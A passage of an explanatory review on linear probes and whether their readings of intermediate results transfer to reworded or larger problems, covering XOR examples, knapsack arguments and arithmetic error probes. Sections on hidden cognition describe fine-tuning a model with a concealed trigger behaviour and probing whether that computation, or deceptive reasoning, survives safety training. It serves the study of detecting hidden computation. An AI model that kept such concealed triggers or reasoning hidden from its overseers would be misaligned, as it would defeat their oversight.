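# Do probes for intermediate results carry over to new problems? A test of whether a model computes its answers internally

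## Probes, intermediate results, and deep and shallow computation

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from the internal state of a neural network. Most of the networks discussed here are language models, which take text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. A language model can often answer a question that a person would solve in steps without writing down the steps. Given "b = 2 + 3, a = b + 1" and asked for the value of a, it may output 6 without first writing the intermediate result, 5.

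The 5 is an intermediate result, a quantity computed on the way to the answer that need not appear in the text. It is hard to tell from the 6 alone whether the model ever computed a 5 internally. Singh, Le and colleagues, in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, call the two possibilities latent reasoning and pattern completion. Their score compares a model's behaviour under a neutral prompt with its behaviour under prompts that ask for written reasoning or rule it out. Probing uses the model's internal state instead. A researcher trains a probe to output 5 from that state on this problem, 9 on "b = 7 + 2, a = b + 1", and so on, and then tests it on new problems.

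A probe's good score on new problems of the same kind is weak evidence that the model works through the steps, because the probe may rely on something that only correlates with an intermediate result. The transfer test therefore scores the trained probe, unchanged, on problems with different wording or a different number of steps. Some researchers regard a good score on this test as evidence that the model works through the steps. The strength of that evidence depends on what the internal state contains, what a probe can do with it, and what changed between the two sets of problems.

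### How a transformer carries its internal state

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and then updates these vectors in a series of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is the internal state at that point, also called the residual stream. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each state, so a ten-token question produces 320 internal states, in addition to the ten starting vectors.

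Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions: at position i, each of several attention heads computes a weight for every position up to and including i, multiplies the states at those positions by a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately, with a matrix, a nonlinear function and another matrix. Neither part overwrites the state. Both add to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set this out in equations which, without the rescaling that precedes each part, come to

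m(i) = h(i, l−1) + Attention(h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1))

h(i, l) = m(i) + FeedForward(m(i))

where h(i, l) is the internal state at position i after layer l. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the state at the final position into scores for the next token.

Information passes from one layer to the next only through these vectors. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition, with the residual stream as the only channel between components across layers and positions. Probing is reasonable for this reason. If layer 20 uses a 5 that layer 12 computed, the 5 must have been somewhere in the states between them, where a probe can look for it. The equations also limit where and when the 5 can appear. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so no state before the "3" in "b = 2 + 3" can depend on the whole sum, and only the last position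 has access to the entire input. Attention in each layer reads the previous layer's output, so a step that needs a result computed at another position can only happen in a later layer.

### What a linear probe is

The linear probe goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who attached one to every layer of an image classifier. They compared their probes to thermometers, which take a reading at many places without influencing what they measure. The formula is

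p = softmax(Wh + c)

Here h is the internal state, W is a matrix with one row for each possible value of the target, and c is a vector of offsets. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the target is the sum of two digits, it can take the values 0 to 18, so W has 19 rows. A yes/no target needs only one row, and the formula becomes logistic regression, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) writes as a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) of the state times a weight vector. A third version suits numerical targets. It leaves out the softmax or sigmoid and outputs w·h + c directly.

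To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many problems, saves the state at one chosen layer and token position, and labels each saved vector with the correct value of the target. An optimiser then adjusts W and c to fit the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. As Alain and Bengio point out, this fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The probe's score is the share of held-out examples it classifies correctly.

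The online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* gives a typical set-up. It uses 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 more that include a "not". The states come from LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model with 5,120 numbers per state. The probe is a logistic regression trained on 80% of the statements and scored on the remaining 20%. With 2,400 training examples for 5,120 weights, many different probes can fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one results.

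Some probes in that discussion, trained on a version of the model with shuffled weights, scored below 50% on a yes/no question, which should be hard to do. The discussion's author suggested that this happened because the statements were balanced overall. If "India" occurs in more true than false statements in the training part, it must occur in more false than true ones in the rest, so a probe that relies on the word does worse than chance. The transfer test is designed to address this problem.

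A probe's score measures how easy a value is to read, not how much information the state contains. No layer can add information about the input that earlier layers did not have. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, for the correct class of a picture, the error fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block of layers. The layers had rearranged the information so that the probe could read it more easily. They also found that even the random layers of an untrained network reduced the probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. These results are from image models in 2016, but the definition of a linear probe has not changed since.

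The probes are linear because a more flexible classifier, though it would score higher, can do some of the computation itself. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer on two tasks that share their input. Task 1 needed a mod 29 and b mod 31, while Task 2 needed a mod 29 and c mod 23. Linear probes decoded the remainders that the current task needed but could not decode the one it didn't need. Nonlinear probes decoded that one too, presumably by computing it from the information about the raw input that remained in the model's state.

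### Deep and shallow computation

From here on, deep computation means reaching an answer through a chain of intermediate results, each computed from earlier ones. For example, a model could add 2, 3 and 1 by computing 2 + 3 = 5 and then 5 + 1 = 6. Shallow computation means reaching the answer without such a chain, by lookup or by many parallel rules of thumb. The model could have seen "2, 3, 1" with 6 often enough to recall the answer from memory. Or it could combine many rules, such as one that estimates the answer's size and another that determines whether it is odd or even, to single out 6.

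A model can reach the same answers through different intermediate results, so correct answers alone don't show which ones it computes. Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute the remainder of a² − b² after division by 113, for all 12,769 pairs of inputs from 0 to 112. Since a² − b² equals (a + b)(a − b), the model could square first and then subtract, or add and subtract first and then multiply. Probes on the state after the attention part decoded a² and −b² about as well as possible, and a + b and a − b about as badly as possible. Separate tests that interfered with the computation mostly also indicated that the model squares first. A researcher who probes for a particular intermediate result is therefore testing a hypothesis about how the model computes, and a negative result may only mean that the model reaches the answer another way.

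The example also shows that depth in this sense is different from the number of layers. The model had a single layer, yet it reached its answers through intermediate results. A 32-layer model has room for a long chain of steps, but it can also compute an answer in a shallow way. Every part of a transformer adds to the state, so the final scores are a sum of contributions, and Ferrando and colleagues show how to split that sum into paths. One path runs from the token vector to the output without passing through any layer's attention or feed-forward part. Others pass through only one attention head.

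*Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* uses "deep" and "shallow" in a sense taken from psychology, where the shallow answer to a trick question is the intuitive one and the deep answer is the correct one that takes reflection. Its experiments vary the prompt and record which of these answers a model prefers. Here, the words instead describe different ways of arriving at the same answer. A correct reply that a model had memorised for a well-known trick question would be deep in the psychological sense but shallow in the sense used here.

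### From a surviving probe to an intermediate result

Suppose every training problem has the form "b = n + 3, a = b + 1", with only n varying, and a probe for b scores 100% on new problems of this form. The probe may have found b, but it may equally have found a trace of the token n, since b is always n + 3, or the model's final answer a, since b is always a − 1. The score would be 100% in all three cases, so we can't tell from it which one the probe found.

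On the new problem "b = 2 + 6, a = b + 1", the right value of b is 8, but a probe that depends on n outputs 5. On "b = 2 + 3, a = b + 4", the right value is 5, but a probe that depends on the final answer outputs 8. A probe for b itself is right on both. In general, the researcher lists the other things that go along with the probed value on the old problems, then uses new problems that keep the value well defined but break its link to those things. A probe that depended on one of them should now fail, so a probe that still works is evidence that the state holds the intermediate result in the same form as before.

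In practice, researchers can't list every correlate, so they change the problems more drastically, hoping to break many correlations at once. A format shift changes how a problem is worded or laid out. For example, the sum above becomes "Ben has two apples and picks three more, and Ann has one more than Ben." A size shift changes the number of steps, the length of the problem or, in a game, the size of the board, as when a researcher trains a probe on chains of two sums and tests it on chains of five. Format shifts can expose probes that depend on particular symbols or positions in the text, and size shifts can expose probes that depend on a fixed length. Either kind of shift can still leave some correlations intact. The apple problem keeps the original's "plus three, then plus one", so both of the false probes above would still pass a test made up of such rewordings. A probe's success after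 a shift is stronger evidence the less likely that success would have been if the probe depended on a correlate, and this likelihood differs between experiments.

Neuroscientists apply the same reasoning to recordings of nerve cells, using a score called cross-condition generalisation performance. To compute it, they train a decoder (their word for a probe) on some experimental conditions and test it on others. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* contrasts this with the ordinary score, for which the training and test trials come from the same set of conditions. A variable that passes the stricter test counts as being in an "abstract format".

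A probe's errors can be as informative as its score. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* describes experiments in which animals solved a series of problems that kept the same order of events but moved the ports the animals had to visit. The experimenters trained a decoder for the stage of the trial on one problem and ran it on another. When the decoder made errors on activity from the prefrontal cortex, it mostly picked the other event that could happen at the same point in the sequence. When it made errors on activity from a part of the hippocampus, it mostly picked whatever had belonged to the same physical port before. The probe that outputs 5 for "2 + 6" makes the same sort of error as the decoder did on hippocampal activity, since the 5 clearly comes from the 2.

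Transfer can also appear with practice. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that early in training, cells that distinguished two contexts with one pair of colours tended not to distinguish them with another (a correlation of −0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set of stimuli worked on the other.

Even when a probe still works after every change, the test shows only that a value is readable, meaning that a probe can decode it. The model uses the value only if changing it changes the output. Researchers test this by patching, which means replacing all or part of the internal state with the corresponding part from another problem, for example one where b is 7, and checking whether the answer moves from 6 to 8.

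### How to score a transfer

The accuracy of a transferred probe is hard to interpret on its own, because the new problems may be harder for any probe to read. The usual remedy is to compare it with the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the new problems. *How well do truth probes generalise?* calls the ratio of the two "recovered accuracy". For each dataset, the paper trains probes with eight methods on ten of the model's layers, picks the best one on validation data, and uses its accuracy on separate test data as the ceiling. The recovered accuracy of a probe trained on another dataset is its accuracy divided by this ceiling, capped at 100%.

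The experiment tested probes on true and false statements, not intermediate results. It used Llama-2-13b-chat, a model from 2023, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. Across 18 datasets, 36% of the probes at layer 13 or later recovered more than 80%, and the best one recovered 92.8% on average.

These percentages overstate how well the probes do, because they include accuracy that guessing would achieve. On a balanced yes/no question, guessing gives 50%. If the ceiling is 99%, a probe that has learned nothing still "recovers" about half of it. A probe that recovers 80% has an accuracy of 79%, which is about 60% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The ratio also misleads when the ceiling is low. A reader of the experiment objected that a random probe would reach 100% recovered accuracy, and the author replied that the ceiling comes from the best of all probes, which a random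 one would not match. The reply is right if some probe does well, but if none does, the ceiling is near chance and even a random probe recovers almost all of it. The ratio should therefore be reported together with the ceiling.

### A worked example: the XOR of two bits

The XOR of two bits, x₁ and x₂, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model's internal state holds only a copy of each bit, meaning a trace of the input on which the model has done no computation. A linear probe computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

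No such probe can be right on all four pairs. The scores for (0,1) and (1,0) would both have to be above 0.5, so their sum would be above 1. The scores for (0,0) and (1,1) would both have to be 0.5 or less, so their sum would be at most 1. But both sums equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c. A linear probe can therefore get at most three of the four pairs right, or 75%. It does this with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and c = 0, for example, which amounts to computing "x₁ or x₂".

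When training excludes (1,1), this same probe scores 100% on the other three pairs, because XOR and OR agree on them. On (1,1) it gives 2, but the correct value is 0. The transfer test works as it should here, since the error on the new case shows that the model never computed the XOR.

Now suppose the model does compute the XOR and holds it in a third direction of the state with strength s, so that the state is (x₁, x₂, s·XOR). Training on (1,0) requires w₁ + s·w₃ = 1, and training on (0,1) requires w₂ + s·w₃ = 1. The pair (0,0) would force the offset c to be 0, so c can be dropped. These two equations in three unknowns have infinitely many solutions. One is the intended probe, with w₃ = 1/s and no weight on the copies of x₁ and x₂. Another is the OR probe, with no weight on the computed XOR. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights, finds the minimum-norm solution,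 which has the smallest sum of squared weights and is neither of these two probes.

By symmetry w₁ and w₂ are equal, and both are 1 − s·w₃. Minimising 2(1 − s·w₃)² + w₃² gives w₃ = 2s/(1 + 2s²), which leaves w₁ = w₂ = 1/(1 + 2s²). On (1,1) the XOR is 0, the third direction contributes nothing, and the prediction is

w₁ + w₂ = 2/(1 + 2s²)

At s = 1 this is 0.67, which is above the threshold and therefore wrong. At s = 2 it is 0.22, which is right. The result changes from wrong to right at s ≈ 1.22. In both cases the model computed the XOR, and a probe trained on all four pairs would read it without error. Whether the transferred probe does so depends on how strongly the state holds the XOR compared with the copies.

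In another case, the state holds the AND of the two bits (1 only for the pair (1,1)) but not their XOR. Since XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND, a probe trained on all four pairs again scores 100%. But the AND is always 0 in the three training pairs, so the minimum-norm fit gives it no weight, and the transferred probe fails on (1,1) however strong the AND is.

| State holds copies and | Prediction on (1,1) | Transferred probe, all four pairs | Best direct probe, all four pairs | Recovered accuracy |
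|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 2.00 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| XOR, s = 1 | 0.67 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| XOR, s = 2 | 0.22 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AND, any strength | 2.00 | 75% | 100% | 75% |

The model that computed nothing has a higher recovered accuracy than the one that computed the XOR at strength 1. The accuracies for the XOR at strength 1 are also identical to those for the AND, although only one of these two models contains the target, so a failed transfer cannot distinguish them. The success at s = 2 is more informative, because a linear probe on the copies alone can never get all four pairs right.

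*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* calls this strength "salience" and describes a less obvious way a probe could fail on new problems, because of a property unrelated to its target. Let a be the value of interest and b an unrelated property that never varies in training, and suppose the state also holds the XOR of a and b. If each value is coded as +1 or −1, the XOR is the product ab, up to sign. While b stays at +1, a and ab are equal, and if the state holds them at equal strength, the minimum-norm fit puts half its weight on each. When b flips to −1, the halves cancel and the probe outputs 0 for everything. If the state holds a at twice the strength of ab, the output shrinks to 0.6 of its former size but keeps the right sign, so accuracy stays at 100%. It is less clear how often real models hold such XORs. One participant in the discussion tried a different model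 and dataset and got at most 75% accuracy on XOR, which a representation of OR alone would explain.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, find a related failure without any XOR in the state. A model may represent more concepts than its state has dimensions, as long as few of them are active at once. The concepts then overlap, and a boundary that is straight in terms of the concepts can become curved in terms of the state. Their test resembles the one with the missing pair. Concepts 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 occur together only in the test. A linear probe that is perfect on the training combinations can fail on the new one, even though the state encodes every concept linearly. For a million concepts with a hundred active at a time, they estimate that a suitable nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear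 one about 20,000. A typical state has 4,096, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one.

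## Reading the answer to a hard problem: did the model or the probe do the work?

If a linear probe gets the XOR of two bits right for all four pairs, the model must have done part of the computation. In 2024, a commenter on Colognese's forum post *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks* applied similar reasoning to problems that are hard even for fast computers. The post is about detecting computation that leaves no sign in a model's output. The commenter argued that if a linear probe reliably reads the solution to a hard problem from the internal state, the model must have done nearly all the computation, because a linear map is too weak to solve the problem itself.

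### Knapsacks and semiprimes

The commenter's main example was the 0-1 knapsack problem. There are n items, each with a weight and a value, and the task is to find the most valuable set that fits within a bag's weight limit. Choosing items in order of value per kilogram doesn't always work. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are one of 6 kg worth $9 and two of 5 kg worth $7 each. The 6 kg item has the highest value per kilogram, but nothing else fits with it, while the two 5 kg items fit together and are worth $14.

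The proposed experiment used knapsack problems with ten items. A researcher trains a language model on correct solutions until it is good at the problem, then trains a probe to output the solution from the model's internal state. Next, the researcher trains the model to refuse all knapsack problems and checks whether the probe still works. If it does, the refusal training has removed the answer from the output but not the computation behind it. The commenter wanted to know whether safety training removes deceptive reasoning or only hides it, and chose the knapsack problem as a stand-in because it is much easier to define and test.

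The commenter also gave a more extreme example, which they called unrealistic. It used a large semiprime n = p × q, where p and q are primes and p is the smaller one. Suppose a probe could read the remainder of p after division by 3 from a model. For primes above 3, this remainder is either 1 or 2, so a guess is right about half the time. The remainder of n doesn't determine which. For example, 55 = 5 × 11 and 91 = 7 × 13 both leave 1, but their smaller factors leave 2 and 1. Nobody knows a fast way to factor large semiprimes on an ordinary computer, or to find this remainder without factoring. The commenter concluded that such a model would be doing a lot of work to factor n, even if it didn't use the remainder.

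The conclusion is therefore only about how much work the model does. A probe for the solution could show that the model had solved the problem without showing what method it used or which intermediate results it computed.

### The last step and the correlate

In a footnote, the commenter conceded that the probe may supply the last step. If a problem takes ten layers of computation, the model could do nine and the probe the tenth. A probe that computes the XOR from the two copies and their AND supplies the last step in this way. This barely weakens the argument when the computation is long, but in a short computation the last step may be a large share of the work.

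Scheurer raised a different objection in the same thread, that the model could be computing something that merely correlates with the solution. He also pointed out that a probe's failure would not prove that the model had stopped working on the problem. Even so, he expected the probe to stay fairly accurate after the refusal training, and the commenter agreed this was likely.

Scheurer supported his objection by citing work on the shortcomings of probes. The commenter replied that the main lesson of that work concerned unsupervised probes, which are trained without labels and often find a different property from the one researchers wanted. The argument from hardness does not depend on finding a particular property. If a linear probe consistently gets the solution from whatever the model computes, the probe has little left to compute.

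This reply is convincing if "consistently" means almost always, since anything that reliably reveals the solution to a hard problem must itself be hard to compute, but it is much less convincing if the probe only does better than chance. In many knapsack problems, value per kilogram identifies most of the right items, so a probe that marks each item as "in" or "out" could score well from these ratios alone. A stricter measure is the share of problems where the probe gets the whole set right.

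Number theory has a clear case of such a correlate. *Studying number theory with deep learning* (2025) trains small transformers to recognise squarefree numbers, which are numbers that no square above 1 divides. Checking whether a large number is squarefree is famously difficult, but always guessing "squarefree" is right about 60.8% of the time. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) notes that transformers beat that rate when given only a number's remainders after division by various primes, and that this is unsurprising because divisibility by small primes correlates with having a square factor. Two thirds of squarefree numbers are odd, so answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right about 70% of the time.

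The same transformers struggled to beat guessing on the Möbius function, which also depends on whether the number of prime factors is odd or even. These results concern the models' outputs, but a probe could exploit the same correlations, so a score of 70% on a hard problem can come from solving a very easy one.

### Ten items are not a hard problem

Computer scientists call a problem hard based on how the work of solving it grows with its size. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description. That doesn't imply that a problem with ten items is hard, since ten items have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. A large network could check all of them at once. The total weight and total value of each subset are weighted sums of the inputs, so multiplying by one matrix can compute them all. The network could then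 rule out the subsets that are too heavy and pick the most valuable of the rest, which takes a few wide steps instead of a long chain of steps.

There is also a faster method than checking every subset. As *KNARsack* (2025) explains, the problem is "pseudo-polynomial" when the weights are whole numbers: the work depends on the bag's capacity as well as on the number of items. The method fills in a table of best(i, c), the highest value possible with the first i items and a capacity of c:

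best(i, c) = max( best(i−1, c), best(i−1, c − wᵢ) + vᵢ )

where wᵢ and vᵢ are the weight and value of item i. The first option leaves the item out and the second, available only if the item fits, puts it in. Ten items and a capacity of 100 need about 1,000 entries. *KNARsack* trains a network to predict the intermediate steps of such a method as well as the answer.

*Provably Good Solutions to the Knapsack Problem via Neural Networks* (2020) constructs a network by hand that carries out a similar recursion. Its third hidden layer has P² + P neurons, where P is the number of value levels the network distinguishes, and its second has twice as many. With 100 levels, those layers have 10,100 and 20,200 neurons, which is few for a language model.

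Small factoring problems are also easy because a model with billions of weights has room to store all the answers. There are about 210,000 semiprimes below a million, and the remainder of the smaller factor is essentially one bit for each.

A probe that works on problem sizes absent from its training data would close much of this gap. Twenty items have over a million subsets and thirty have over a billion, so a network that had only learned to compare the 1,024 subsets of ten items would fail. The test also needs larger weights and a larger capacity, because a dynamic-programming table for thirty items and a capacity of 100 still has only about 3,000 entries. Even success on larger problems would not prove that the model uses a long chain of steps, since some problems that look serial have exact shallow solutions.

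The probe has to fit the new problem size. A probe with ten outputs cannot handle twenty items, so the researcher would need one that classifies a single item as "in" or "out" and apply it at each item's position in the text. But a state cannot depend on later tokens, so the state at the first item holds no information about the others. The prompt could list the items twice, with the probe applied to the second list, so that the model has already read every item. In the semiprime example, the same probe fits every size because the remainder always has the same two possible values.

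The test is also informative only if the model can still solve the problem. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) found that language models' success on NP-hard problems depends on how the prompt presents them. If a probe fails after the problem's format or size changes, the researcher needs to check whether the model's answers got worse too.

### The decision-tree experiment

Järviniemi's *An experiment on hidden cognition* (July 2024) used much the same method, with a decision tree instead of the knapsack. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small by current standards, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the problem of how to interpret them remains.

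Each prompt gave nine facts about a fictional user, such as age, gender and education, and asked for a short explanation of one of roughly 2,000 topics. Järviniemi fine-tuned the model to include "surprise" or a related word in its explanation if the user met a certain condition, the trigger, and to answer normally otherwise. The trigger depended on the user's branch of the tree:

- An employed man triggered it if he had a doctorate (25% of users).
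- A man without a job triggered it if he was married (33%).
- A woman with a premium account triggered it if her connection was secure (50%).
- A woman without a premium account triggered it if her age was not 45 (67%).

He generated the facts independently, then filtered the examples so that half of them met the trigger. He argued that a probe was unlikely to get very high accuracy on such a specific condition unless the model did some computation related to it. This argument relies on the state being unlikely to reveal the trigger by accident. It differs from the argument from hardness because a decision tree with three questions per user is easy to evaluate.

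Järviniemi fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. He had also tried more complicated trees, but the model did not learn them accurately. With this tree, the model was correct on 4,039 of 4,096 new prompts, and in all but one of the errors it produced a "surprise" when it should not have. He then trained the model only on normal explanations, whether or not the user met the trigger, and the behaviour almost disappeared after about 200 examples.

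At each stage, he trained a linear probe to detect the trigger from the model's internal state at the first token of its reply. Each probe had 1,000 training examples and 500 test examples.

| Stage | Does the output depend on the trigger? | Probe accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | No | 74% | 24 (the best) |
| After training on the trigger | Yes, about 99% correct | 100% | 13 (the first to reach it) |
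| After training the behaviour away | Almost never | about 90% | 16 |
| After 10,000 examples of normal replies | Almost never | about 85% | 13 |

### What the baseline explains

The 74% is the baseline from the untrained model, which is the ordinary Llama before training on the trigger, not a network with random weights. This model had not been trained to compute the trigger, so the baseline measures how well a probe can do with whatever else the state contains. Järviniemi was not surprised that it beat chance, because gender correlates with the trigger and a separate probe could read gender perfectly. His percentages imply that guessing "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man would be right about 65% of the time.

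A linear probe could beat the baseline even if it used only copies of the facts. Suppose it answers "no" for all men. For women, it adds 1.5 for a secure connection and 1 for an age other than 45, subtracts 0.5 for a premium account, and answers "yes" if the total is above 0.75. This rule is right for every woman except 45-year-olds with a secure connection and no premium account. Its overall accuracy is about 80%.

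But no linear probe can reach 100% from copies. Consider four men who are alike in every other respect:

| Employed | Doctorate | Married | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |

Between them, the two men who meet the trigger have one job, one doctorate and one marriage, and so do the two who don't. A linear probe that relies on copies therefore gives both pairs the same total score, so it must misclassify at least one of the four types of men, as it does with XOR. The rarest type makes up 3.7% of the balanced examples. The same reasoning applies to women and adds another 3.7%, so the probe can be right at most 92.6% of the time.

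The score of 100% after fine-tuning is well above this limit, which is good evidence that the model had computed at least part of the trigger. The later scores of 90% and 85% are below the limit, so they could come from remnants of the computed trigger or from copies of the relevant facts that the first round of fine-tuning had made easier to read. We can't tell which by comparing these scores with the 74%, because the fine-tuning may have changed how strongly the state holds the copies.

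Järviniemi reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He had hoped that the probe's accuracy would stay at 100%, which would have been clear evidence that the computation survived, and he found 90% hard to interpret. Probes for single facts and for branches of the tree gave messy results too. He concluded that training the behaviour away does not undo the earlier training and that its internal traces outlast the behaviour, but otherwise called the experiment "quite uninformative". In hindsight, he would have used made-up features such as random ID numbers, because Llama probably already does some computation with a user's age or gender, which complicates the baseline.

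Järviniemi also tried something closer to the original refusal experiment, which he described in a reply to a comment. He asked the model for the median of a list of numbers, with and without the information that the answer would help someone carry out a harmful plan. The model refused in the harmful version, but probes for the correct answer were about as accurate in both. He took this as a sign that the model was still solving the problem. However, his example list was 23, 15, 33, 30, 25, 21, 28, whose median and mean are both 25. A linear probe can compute a mean from copies of the numbers, so it could get this example right even if the model never computed the median.

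### What a transfer test would have added

The test prompts in the decision-tree experiment came from the same distribution as the training prompts. The trigger depends on seven yes/no conditions, and most of their 128 combinations would have occurred among the 1,000 training examples. Järviniemi did apply a probe trained at the start of the second round of fine-tuning to later versions of the model, but this tests whether the probe transfers between models, not whether it transfers to new problems.

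A more informative test would train the probe on men only and score it on women. The trigger depends on employment, education and marriage among men, but on none of these among women. A probe that relied on copies of these facts would therefore do no better than guessing on women, while one that had found a general signal for "this user meets the trigger" should still work. Unlike the ordinary score, success on this test at the 90% stage would have been good evidence that the computed trigger had survived.

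If the probe had failed to transfer, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the model might represent the trigger in a different direction of the state for each branch of the tree. It would help to run the same test right after the first round of fine-tuning, when the output still followed the trigger. If the probe transferred from men to women at that point but not after the behaviour was gone, the general signal had probably weakened or changed form. If it never transferred, we could learn little from the later failure about what the second round of training had removed.

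## Arithmetic probes moved from bare sums to word problems

Järviniemi tested his probes only on the kind of prompt he had trained them on. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on plain additions, then applied some of them, unchanged, to the steps of written solutions to word problems. The probes kept much of their accuracy, but it is less clear what this implies about how the model adds.

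### Two targets at the equals sign

The model was Gemma 2 2B IT, a small Google model from 2024 with 26 layers. It received sums such as 327 + 471, in which both numbers and the total have three digits. The probes read the internal state at the equals sign, just before the model outputs its answer. Gemma treats each digit as a separate token, so the probes had to predict only the next token, the hundreds digit of the answer. This covers nearly all of the model's mistakes, because the hundreds digit was wrong in 3,328 of the 3,329 errors it made on about 320,000 sums.

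The model gets only about 1% of these sums wrong, so Sun and colleagues selected 800 with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This let them separate two targets, the digit the model is about to output and the correct digit. If the model is about to answer 652 + 185 with 737, the first target for the hundreds digit is 7 and the second is 8. A probe that detected only the model's output would identify the correct digit in just half of the sums.

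They trained four kinds of probe for each target, each with a different assumption about how the state encodes a digit:

- The linear probe computes w·h + c and rounds the result. It assumes that the digits lie in order along a straight line.
- The logistic probe is the softmax probe described earlier, with one weight vector per digit. It assumes only that flat boundaries can separate the digits, in whatever order they lie.
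- The circular probe uses two weight vectors to project the state onto a plane, measures the angle θ of the resulting point and outputs 10θ/2π. It assumes that the digits lie around a circle like the hours on a clock, 36 degrees apart, with 9 next to 0.
- The MLP probe is a small neural network with 512 hidden units. It assumes little about the encoding, but it can do some of the computation itself.

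The linear probe did badly at every layer. The other three improved with depth and reached about 92% accuracy for the model's output in the last few layers, and over 90% for the correct digit. This pattern is consistent with the model representing the digits in a circle. Flat boundaries can separate ten points on a circle, but a projection onto a line puts digits from opposite sides on top of each other.

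In principle, the probes could have done the addition themselves, since addition is easier for a probe than XOR. If the state held each input digit as a value on a line, a weighted sum of those values would give the total. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes to read the six input digits at layer 5, and these were right 88% to 100% of the time. Yet the correct hundreds digit only became readable with high accuracy in much deeper layers. This suggests the probes weren't doing the addition, because a probe that could add would have had most of what it needed at layer 5. The control isn't conclusive, because later layers may hold the same digits in a form that is easier to add. The paper concludes only that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result that the model has already computed.

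### What survived the move

The researchers made the word problems by taking addition-only questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and replacing the numbers with random three-digit ones. In one problem, Sarah buys 771, 611 and 505 pounds of three kinds of flour and already has 758 pounds at home. The model had to write each step as an equation, and it gave 2,745 pounds instead of the correct 2,645.

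The probes transferred to the word-problem steps were error detectors, which predict whether the model's next digit will be correct. One version compares the outputs of two digit probes, one for each target. Another is a single MLP trained directly on "right" and "wrong" labels. Detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate on the word-problem steps, while detectors trained on those steps were 80% to 90% accurate. If guessing gives 50% and the ceiling is 90%, the transferred detectors achieved almost nine tenths of the possible improvement over guessing.

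This format shift changes only the text around the sum. The sum still has the form "a+b=", and the probe still reads the state at the equals sign. A harder test let the model reason in ordinary sentences. Its probes were trained on bare sums with three to five digits, and they read the state just before the first digit of each result. In the table, a dash means the paper gives no result for that combination, and the free-form figures are the best over all layers.

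| Probe | Bare sums | Equation steps, trained there | Equation steps, trained on bare sums | Free-form steps, trained on bare sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's digit, logistic | about 92% | about 92% | – | 87% |
| Model's digit, circular | about 92% | about 85% | – | 66% |
| Correct digit, logistic | over 90% | 80–90% | – | 64% |
| Correct digit, MLP | over 90% | 80–90% | – | 69% |
| Best error detector | about 95% | 80–90% | about 85% | 72% |

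The 87% is less impressive than it looks, because the probed digit is the next token. The ten digit rows of the model's output matrix are therefore already a logistic probe for it. The model uses these rows in every format, so they work as a probe in all of them. A trained probe that closely matches these rows in the late layers will also transfer, however the model arrived at the digit.

This explanation does not work for the correct digit. The free-form steps were balanced between right and wrong ones, so a probe that read the model's output perfectly would score 50% on the correct digit. The actual scores were 64% and 69%, so the probes still picked up some information about the correct answer, though much less than on bare sums.

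The error detectors are harder to interpret. A single network trained to label answers right or wrong may have learned to recognise sums the model tends to get wrong, which wouldn't require the correct answer. The paper's attempt at self-correction also suggests that the model makes little use of the information the detectors find. The detector flagged 200 word-problem steps, of which 178 were wrong. When the researchers told the model that the step looked suspicious and had it try again, it corrected at most 21 of the 178.

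Sun and colleagues also got good results on subtraction, on sums with up to five digits, and on a second model, Phi-3. But they trained new probes for each of these, so these results do not test transfer. They do not report applying a probe trained on three-digit sums to five-digit sums, which would have been a size shift.

### A shared code for numbers

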